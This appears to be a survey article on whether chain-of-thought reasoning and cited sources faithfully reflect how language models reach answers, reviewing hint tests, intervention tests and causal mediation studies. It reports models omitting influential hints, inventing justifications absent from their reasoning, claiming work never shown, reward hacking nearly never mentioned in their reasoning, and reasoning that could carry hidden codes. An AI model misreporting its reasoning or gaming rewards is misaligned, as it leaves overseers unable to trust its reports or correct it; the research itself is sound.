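# Chain-of-thought and evidence-grounded explanations in AI systems: faithfulness, transparency and user trust

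## Two kinds of explanation and what it means for one to be faithful

Two kinds of explanation have become common in products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes before its final answer. An evidence-grounded explanation ties the claims in an answer to retrieved documents, usually through citations or quoted passages. Researchers ask whether these explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the system produced the answer. They also ask how people act after reading an explanation, and in particular whether it helps them accept right answers and catch wrong ones.

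Researchers disagree sharply about the chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that about a quarter explicitly treat it as a way of interpreting models. They argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that much of the evidence for this pessimism does not distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. Much of the disagreement is over definitions, which are hard to understand without some idea of where the text comes from.

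### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one more. Software adds the new token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Most current models are transformers. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and other layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

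Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use results from complexity theory to explain the limits of this fixed series of operations. A single pass struggles to run a search where each step depends on the result of the previous one and the search stops only when it reaches its goal. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because each token becomes input to the next pass. Later passes can therefore use partial results, and the text can continue for as long as the problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

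The theorem gives the best reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative. On hard problems, the text can be part of the computation and not just a commentary on it. But the theorem doesn't show that a given problem needed the written steps, or that the words play the role in the computation that a human reader would assume.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defining a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached what was then the best accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Other researchers soon got a similar effect by just telling models to think step by step.

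Reasoning models need no such prompting, because their developers train them to write long chains of thought. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI gives a detailed account of one recipe. For each training question the model produces 16 outputs. A program scores them by fixed rules: one reward for a correct final answer (a number that matches the solution, or code that passes its tests) and one for placing the reasoning between designated markers. The training algorithm then compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

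$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. During training, the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its responses also grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and included checks and fresh attempts that nobody had written into the training data.

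DeepSeek-AI scored the final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". This matters for faithfulness because training makes reasoning text more likely when it leads to right answers, whether or not it gives a reader a true picture of how the model reached them. The model therefore has no incentive to make its reasoning look good or to make it accurate. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly less useful to the computation, and the model became slightly worse at its tasks. A later training stage also scored the reasoning text for harmful content, which put some pressure on how the reasoning looked.

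### Raw text, summaries and afterthoughts

Users of commercial products mostly don't see the raw chain of thought, which is the full reasoning text the model generates. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns this text. Developers can request a shortened summary, which a different model writes, but recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the reasoning runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and a summary is returned only on request. In its worked example, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary mentions considering a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct reply, and the answer is a single plain sentence. A reader cannot tell whether the raw text contained any such deliberation.

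Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read everything it writes, including its raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) nevertheless advises developers not to show the raw chain to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's own instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content. Because the summary is edited by design, there is a gap between it and the raw chain, in addition to the gap between the raw chain and the model's computation. A study of raw chains measures only the gap between the chain and the computation.

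A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer, to justify it, typically because a user has asked how it got there. The explanation therefore can't have helped to produce the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that answering and explaining may be quite different processes inside the model, and may not even use the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

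Whether reasoning appears before or after the answer does not settle whether it is a rationalisation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that contribute to the model's computation from chains that serve mainly as rationalisation, even though both come before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of rationalisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the prompt said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like a forward calculation, but inside the model the researchers traced the intermediate value of 0.8 back to the user's 4, divided by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one.

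### Answers built on retrieved documents

During training, a model stores many claims in its parameters. Some are wrong, and none comes with a source. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with documents when it is asked a question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a typical RAG pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into 100-token chunks, added the page title to the start of each chunk and indexed them. For each question, BM25, a ranking formula based on matching words, retrieved 30 chunks. A neural ranking model then reordered them, and the top five went into the prompt with the question. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for this kind of work, predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote a version with citations.

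In some systems, the model answers from its parameters alone, and software then looks for documents that agree. In others, the model reads retrieved passages before answering, but the citations come from a separate search. Wallat and colleagues regard both designs as unfaithful from the outset, because the system chooses citations in a different step from the one that produces the answer. When the model writes its own citations, as Command R+ does, they may or may not reflect what it used. The reader sees the same kind of output from all three designs, a sentence with a reference attached.

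Search agents run this procedure in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then issues a tool call, a structured request such as a search query. Software carries out the request and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then reason about the results and either search again or answer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI document reasoning between tool calls as a standard feature of their models. A search agent can therefore give both kinds of explanation. Its reasons for choosing a query or dropping a result would appear, if anywhere, in the chain of thought, since the citations in the final answer show only the sources it kept.

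### What "faithful" means

Most of this literature takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper predates chains of thought and discusses methods for explaining models such as text classifiers, but its definition still applies. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the reader likes the explanation or whether the prediction is correct.

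Plausibility, the property people most often mistake for faithfulness, is how convincing human readers find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns to produce convincing text, but nothing in its training leads it to describe the model accurately. They also imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously poor explanation.

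Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people should not rate faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to rate it would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure only plausibility. They also argued that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights parts of the input as its "explanation", choosing random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer.

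Faithfulness must also be kept separate from correctness. An explanation method has to work on wrong answers as well as right ones, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject any faithfulness test that scores explanations against human-provided labels. Such a test brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. For step-by-step text, Nwadike and colleagues define a further kind of correctness called validity, which means that each step is correct under the rules of its subject and that the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A chain can be valid or faithful without being both. A program can often check validity by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

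Completeness is how much of what influenced the answer the explanation mentions. It is harder to separate from faithfulness, and the definitions in use conflict. *ReFIne* (2025), which presents a training method for reasoning models, makes completeness part of faithfulness by requiring a trace to state every condition that influences the solution. Zaman and Srivastava object that a transformer's computation runs through many components at once while a written narrative is sequential, so turning one into the other loses information even when the result is honest. Jacovi and Goldberg had made much the same point years earlier. They argued that an explanation is an approximation, so it will diverge from the process on some inputs and a critic can always find a counterexample. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed degrees of faithfulness, which might vary by model,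 task or region of the input space.

It is better to use separate terms for whether an explanation's contents match the process (faithfulness) and how much of the process it contains (completeness). Under this split, an explanation that lists only true but minor influences and omits the decisive one would score well on faithfulness, so neither score means much without the other.

### Why every test relies on a proxy

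Explanations need testing because a model's reasons can't be read directly from its internals, even though a developer holds the weights and can record every number in a forward pass. A single artificial neuron typically takes part in many unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model" that approximates the original with 30 million components that are easier to interpret. It reconstructs the original imperfectly and doesn't attempt to explain how the attention layers choose what to attend to. It gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what was going on. They therefore treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or swapping components in the real model and observing the output. Chains of thought run to thousands of words, and *Tracing the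 thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's overview of the same research, reports that even a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human work to analyse.

Outside researchers are often at a greater disadvantage. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) note in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that many models are proprietary as well as enormous, and that there is no record of the true explanation to compare with the model's. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are observable consequences that a faithful explanation should have. A hint test adds a cue to the prompt and, when the cue changes the answer, checks whether the reasoning text mentions it. An intervention test changes the reasoning text or the model and checks whether the answer changes.

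Each proxy rests on an assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out those they found in the work of their time:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

None of these assumptions is reliable. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can get the same answer to every sum by different methods, so the first is not true in general.

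Parcalabescu and Frank go further and argue that the usual tests do not measure faithfulness at all. The tests edit a model's input and compare its outputs, without examining the internal process that the definition is about. They argue that the tests instead measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several of the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely for the same models and data, which would not be expected if the tests all measured one property well.

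*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of an input shifts the model's output, the experimenter has learned that the true process depends on that part in this context, and can then check whether the explanation reflects the dependence. Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a sounder result, since one well-known method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal states often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. The paper's reply seems right but limited, because dependence shows that part of the input mattered without showing how. A chain of thought that "fails" has also failed only a particular test, and Zaman and Srivastava found that many chains that fail a hint test pass tests of another design.

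### Four cases

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is 398. The second product should be 68 and the total 408. If an experimenter changes the 58 to 68 in the model's text, lets the model continue, and gets 408, then the answer depended on the written steps. The explanation is faithful even though the calculation it reports is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues propose this kind of test, which changes a step that should matter and checks whether the answer changes to match. Faithfulness also makes the explanation useful, because a reader who spots the error has found the actual cause of the wrong answer.

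Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another working out its last digit, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't match the method the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without such guidance. On that reading, the mismatch is not deceit, because the model learned the two skills separately.

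An explanation can be faithful but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the same model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it forms an internal representation of Texas before it outputs "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, the output became "Sacramento". They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip the intermediate step. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore be faithful but omit the direct connections, though few people would mind the omission.

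A reader might mind the omission in the set-up that Zaman and Srivastava studied. There the prompt for a multiple-choice question includes a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. The model switches to that option and writes a chain of thought about the subject matter, without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava present evidence that such a chain can still carry part of the remark's influence to the answer, and they call many such chains incomplete where others have called them unfaithful. They don't claim that every chain is faithful. Their distinction is sound, but how much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to find out. For a reader who wants to know whether the model defers to authority, the chain leaves out the one relevant fact.

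The last case, from Wallat and colleagues, concerns citations. A user asks a system for the capital of Germany, and the system receives two retrieved documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The system answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its parameters, as it easily could, and then matched it to a document that agreed. The citation is correct either way because the document supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the document helped cause the answer. Readers can't tell which happened, because the output is identical in both cases. They could at least detect a problem if the system cited the nightlife document, which mentions Berlin but doesn't support the claim.

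### How an answer arose and why it is right

An explanation can serve as a history of an answer or as a justification for it. A history describes how the answer arose, and its standard is faithfulness. A justification gives grounds for thinking the answer is right, and its standards are validity (whether the steps hold) and support (whether the source backs the claim). Carrying the 1 is a valid justification of 95 but a false history of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got there. The botched multiplication is an accurate history of how its answer arose, but it gives no grounds for thinking that answer is right.

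Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany can check the cited document without knowing how the model reached its answer. A mathematician can likewise check a proof line by line, whatever produced it. How the model reached its answer becomes important when the reader can't check the justification. Parcalabescu and Frank accordingly see the greatest need for measuring faithfulness where people can't judge a model's answers. It also matters when the question is about the system rather than the answer. A judge given a prediction about reoffending may need to know whether the defendant's neighbourhood affected the score, and a sound argument for the same score based on other facts would not answer that question.

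Justifications and histories are easy to confuse because both appear as the same kind of fluent paragraph or numbered reference. A justification protects only readers who check it. A reader who mistakes it for a history may feel reassured that the system "worked it out properly", even though the text may contain no information about how the system reached its answer.

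## Does the reasoning text admit what moved the answer?

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on the hint test. In this test, the experimenter gives the model a reason to choose a particular answer, and so knows one thing that its chain of thought should include.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a standard version with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
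2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the hinted option.
4. Check whether the second chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of kept cases with an acknowledgement:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{cases that switched and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{cases that switched}}$$

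The third step supplies the evidence that the hint mattered, so the test has nothing to measure when a model ignores hints. This step also lets in some noise, because a model may change its answer between runs for unrelated reasons and land on the hinted option by luck. An honest chain of thought could not attribute such a switch to the hint. Young's data suggest a rough ceiling on these accidents. One hint added no text and only moved the target option to first place, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. Accidents at that rate would hardly matter for a hint that caused 3,000 switches, but they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches under the weakest written hint.

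Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned the features.

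### What reasoning models acknowledge

Those models wrote out their steps because a prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off.

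The same researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to get its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. As training made the models exploit the hints more, the share of chains of thought that mentioned doing so stayed below 2%. That fits a reward based only on final answers, which gives a model no incentive to mention the shortcut.

Young tested the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with one, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints caused models to switch answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from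 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Model size explained almost none of this spread. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than their predecessors. Young attributes this to better training, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend.

Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to an expert's opinion or to their own earlier answer. They acknowledged the claim about their earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key. Young had predicted the lowest rates for hints placed in metadata or framed as what an automated grader expects. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking, while admitting deference to a professor or to a past answer conflicts with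 training to reason independently. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern depends on who counts the acknowledgments.

### How much depends on the judge

In step four, a person or a classifier has to decide whether a chain acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares different classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. One was a two-stage pipeline that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three language models. The other was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The pipeline gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, and the Sonnet judge gave 69.7%.

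| Hint | What the prompt contains | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours the option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose the option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | An answer key in formatting tags names the option | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects the option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed the option | 88.4% | 79.4% |

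Sycophancy hints rank first for acknowledgement under the pipeline but second from last under the Sonnet judge. Only the pipeline counted an acknowledgement in 883 sycophancy cases, and only the Sonnet judge did in two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.06 for these hints. Model rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first under the pipeline to seventh under the Sonnet judge and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rising from ninth to third.

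Young attributes the gap to two definitions of acknowledgement. One requires only that the text mention the hint, while the other requires it to present the answer as depending on the hint. For example, a chain of thought might note that the professor chose B, analyse the chemistry, and report also arriving at B. The pipeline counts this as acknowledgement because the text mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. Young thinks both readings are defensible and doesn't choose between them.

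The stricter reading seems closer to what faithfulness means, though. In every case in the set, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a chain that presents the new answer as the result of independent analysis probably misreports what happened, even if it mentions the professor. The looser reading suits someone scanning for suspicious influences, who only needs to see the word "professor" to start asking questions.

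The choice of judge also helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% for faithfulness in the Anthropic study but 74.8% in Young's, or 94.8% under Young's pipeline. Young gives two further reasons for the difference. The newer hints were more explicit, which may make them easier to notice and put into words, and the hosted model may have changed since the first study. Nobody has separated the three effects. A faithfulness score of 39% is therefore close to meaningless unless the hints and the judge are also reported. Still, in both studies R1 left out a decisive hint in a substantial share of cases, about a quarter on Young's main measure.

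### Acknowledged in the thinking, missing from the answer

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords linked to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
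|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The direction of the gap is hard to dispute, but its size is less certain because the keyword lists include ordinary words. "Consistent" counts as acknowledging the hint about an earlier answer, "source" as acknowledging the metadata, and "evaluation" as acknowledging the grader. Such words are likely to appear anyway in a chain of several thousand tokens, but not in a short answer.

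Young's description of the models as suppressing what they know overstates much of the evidence. In most of the extreme cases that Young read, the answer was a single letter, which leaves out the hint along with all other reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed hints in 819 cases and never mentioned one in its answer, often because the answer contained no explanation.

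Other cases look worse. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included an acknowledgement that the medical evidence favoured one option, but its answer gave the hinted option and supported it with a physiological mechanism absent from the chain. One GPT-OSS-120B chain included a plan not to state outright that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". By contrast, R1's answer to a question about press freedom disclosed that it was based on the hint about unauthorised access to the answer key. These examples come from a reading of about 60 cases, so they show that invented justifications occur, but not how often. They also suggest that the chain of thought is a better place than the answer to look for a hint's influence, but most users of commercial products see only the answer or a summary.

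### Hints that arrive through tools

In all these experiments the hint was in the user's message, but a search agent gets most of its material from tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of a cue makes a difference. The cues concerned the user's preferences, such as whether the user leans liberal or conservative, and the questions invited an opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same cue text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

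To meet the standard, a chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. There was a related gap in the share of all answers that silently followed the cue. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. A second judge gave every model a higher rate of meeting the standard, but the main pattern held.

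Part of the gap may reflect weaker influence from the cue rather than weaker reporting of it, and this explanation deserves more attention than it gets. Each preference had two sides, and the answers that counted took the cued side only 43% to 58% of the time, with the lowest figure for raw material from tools. Some of the matching answers would probably have been the same without the cue. If models are less influenced by what tools return, more of the matches in that condition are coincidences, and there is no influence to report in the chain of thought. The finding still matters for agents, because a reader can't conclude much from the absence of a retrieved document in the reasoning.

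### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran hint tests, mostly on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the cases where the model switched its answer failed. Many of these cases still passed tests that delete the chain or make the model unlearn one of its steps.

Their next argument uses repeated sampling. If a silent chain is merely incomplete, they reason, then other chains for the same question should sometimes include the missing hint. They generated 128 samples per question and kept the $n$ samples whose answer switched to the hinted option. If $c$ of these acknowledge the hint, the probability that a random draw of $k$ samples contains at least one acknowledgement is

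$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 10 samples switched and 2 of them acknowledge the hint. There are 210 ways to choose 4 of the 10 samples, and 70 of those include only samples that don't acknowledge the hint. The score for $k=4$ is therefore $1 - 70/210$, or about 0.67, compared with 0.2 for a single sample. If none of the 10 acknowledges the hint, the score is zero for every $k$.

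Under the professor hint, the score for Gemma 3 4B rose to almost 0.9 at $k=16$, while the two small Llama models rose less and stayed below 0.5. Under the metadata hint, the scores for these models barely changed. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a formatting tag, as worth mentioning. They take the rising scores as a sign of incompleteness, meaning that the hint influences every sample but only some chains mention it. They would expect similar growth for every kind of hint if models were instead faithful only occasionally and at random.

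This last step doesn't hold up well, because a difference in starting rates is enough to produce both the steep curve and the nearly flat one, whatever was happening in the chains that didn't acknowledge the hint. In the paper's results for Gemma 3 4B with one chain per question, the judge found an acknowledgement in about 18% of switched cases under the professor hint and 0.5% under the metadata hint. Sixteen independent draws at those rates would contain at least one acknowledgement about 96% and 8% of the time. The metric therefore shows that the model can mention the professor, but not whether a particular chain that didn't was honest, and a reader normally sees only one chain.

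The judge is a further weakness. Zaman and Srivastava compared its labels with their own on 100 cases. They agreed with only 36% of its acknowledgement labels, and it found only 31% of the chains they had marked as acknowledging the hint. They argue that false acknowledgements matter little because their analysis concerns the silent chains, and their deletion and unlearning results did hold up when they kept only chains with no hint-related words. But faithful@k counts acknowledgements, so each extra sample adds another chance of a false one. With the 11% false-positive rate they report, sixteen independent samples would produce at least one false acknowledgement about 85% of the time. Because the metadata curves are flat, errors can't be that common for every hint. They may well be concentrated on the professor hint, where it is hardest to distinguish mentioning the hint from depending on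 it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two larger models, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. Llama behaved much like the small models. Qwen's curve rose even under the metadata hint, though less than under the professor hint, so failing to mention metadata isn't inherent to language models.

### Tracing the hint through the text

Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. Here the hint is the cause and the chain of thought is in between. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains the model writes for each, using only cases where $c_h$ doesn't mention the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted option, then

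$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the original chain. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint and gives the model the chain it wrote with the hint present. If the model still leans towards the professor's option, the chain must carry some of the hint's influence.

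For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect generally dominated for metadata hints, which fits the idea that the model takes the answer from the tag and then writes a justification. With a subtler hint that marked the suggested option with black squares, the indirect effect generally dominated. Unusually, the chains Qwen-3-32B wrote under a metadata hint made the hinted option less likely once the hint was removed.

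So these silent chains do influence the answer, and it is wrong to call them all post-hoc rationalisations. But this doesn't show that they are honest, because a persuasive rationalisation would also push the model towards the hinted answer when the model reads it back. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's example chains are rationalisations of this kind. One reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed, and others introduce factual errors that were absent without the hint. A reader of such a chain can see the argument that led the model to its answer, but can't tell why the model changed the meaning of a word to reach it.

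They are right, though, to object to the label "unfaithfulness". Failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that what the chain of thought says is false, so papers that report "unfaithfulness" rates from hint tests should call them rates of non-acknowledgement.

### Contradictions without planted hints

The incompleteness defence is weaker when a model's chains contradict one another. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair compares the same two things in opposite orders, so one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question 10 times.

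One pair of questions asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question by comparing hemispheres. For the second, it instead reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each chain of thought looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that the model's standard changed with the wording.

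The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. And the model had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04% (two pairs).

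These percentages are much lower than the hint-test results for the same two models, but the two tests use different denominators. Hint tests count only cases where something is known to have moved the answer, while this test counts all pairs, including the many where the model had no bias to reveal. The low figures are also near the limit of what the method can detect. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs remain ambiguous after filtering, so a handful of flagged pairs may reflect ambiguous questions rather than bad reasoning. The higher rates are more reliable and barely changed when the researchers varied the sampling temperature.

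The main rival explanation is recall. Changing the wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and its stated reasoning could then faithfully show how it reached each answer. In the median model, recall might explain the 52% of flagged pairs that involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. It can't explain another 18%, in which the argument changed but the facts stayed the same, as in the river example. The researchers also found traces of the yes-or-no lean in a model's internal state before it began to reason, though they acknowledge that this finding is preliminary.

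The researchers found a different kind of misstatement in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for one case of a problem, then claimed that "after careful examination of the constraints" no solution existed for any larger case. The final answer was right, but the chain showed no such examination, and claiming work that was never shown is hard to excuse as compression. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a fresh conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

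### What developers report about current models

Nearly all of these figures describe open-weight models or commercial models from 2024 and 2025. For the newest commercial models, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none of the three reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit. The audit still finds unfaithful thinking consistently, but less often in more capable models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning text is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety frameworks.

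A good score on hint tests wouldn't prove that the reasoning text is faithful either. Davies and Bearman point out that these tests check for justifications built around an answer the model already had. They don't detect a chain whose length helps the computation but whose words are irrelevant, or one that carries information in a hidden code. Detecting those requires changing the text and observing how that affects the answer.

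## Does the answer depend on the reasoning text?

An answer depends causally on a chain of thought if changing the chain, but not the question, would change the answer or the model's confidence in it. A chain can affect the answer without disclosing what influenced the model, or disclose an influence without affecting the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found chains that never mentioned a hint but still shifted the model towards the hinted option. In the opposite case, a model told that a professor favours option B might write that it is following the professor, but give B with the same confidence if an experimenter deleted the whole chain. That chain would pass a hint test even though the answer didn't depend on it.

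### Editing the written steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits to the reasoning text that many later intervention tests build on. The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter chat model and collected 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models.

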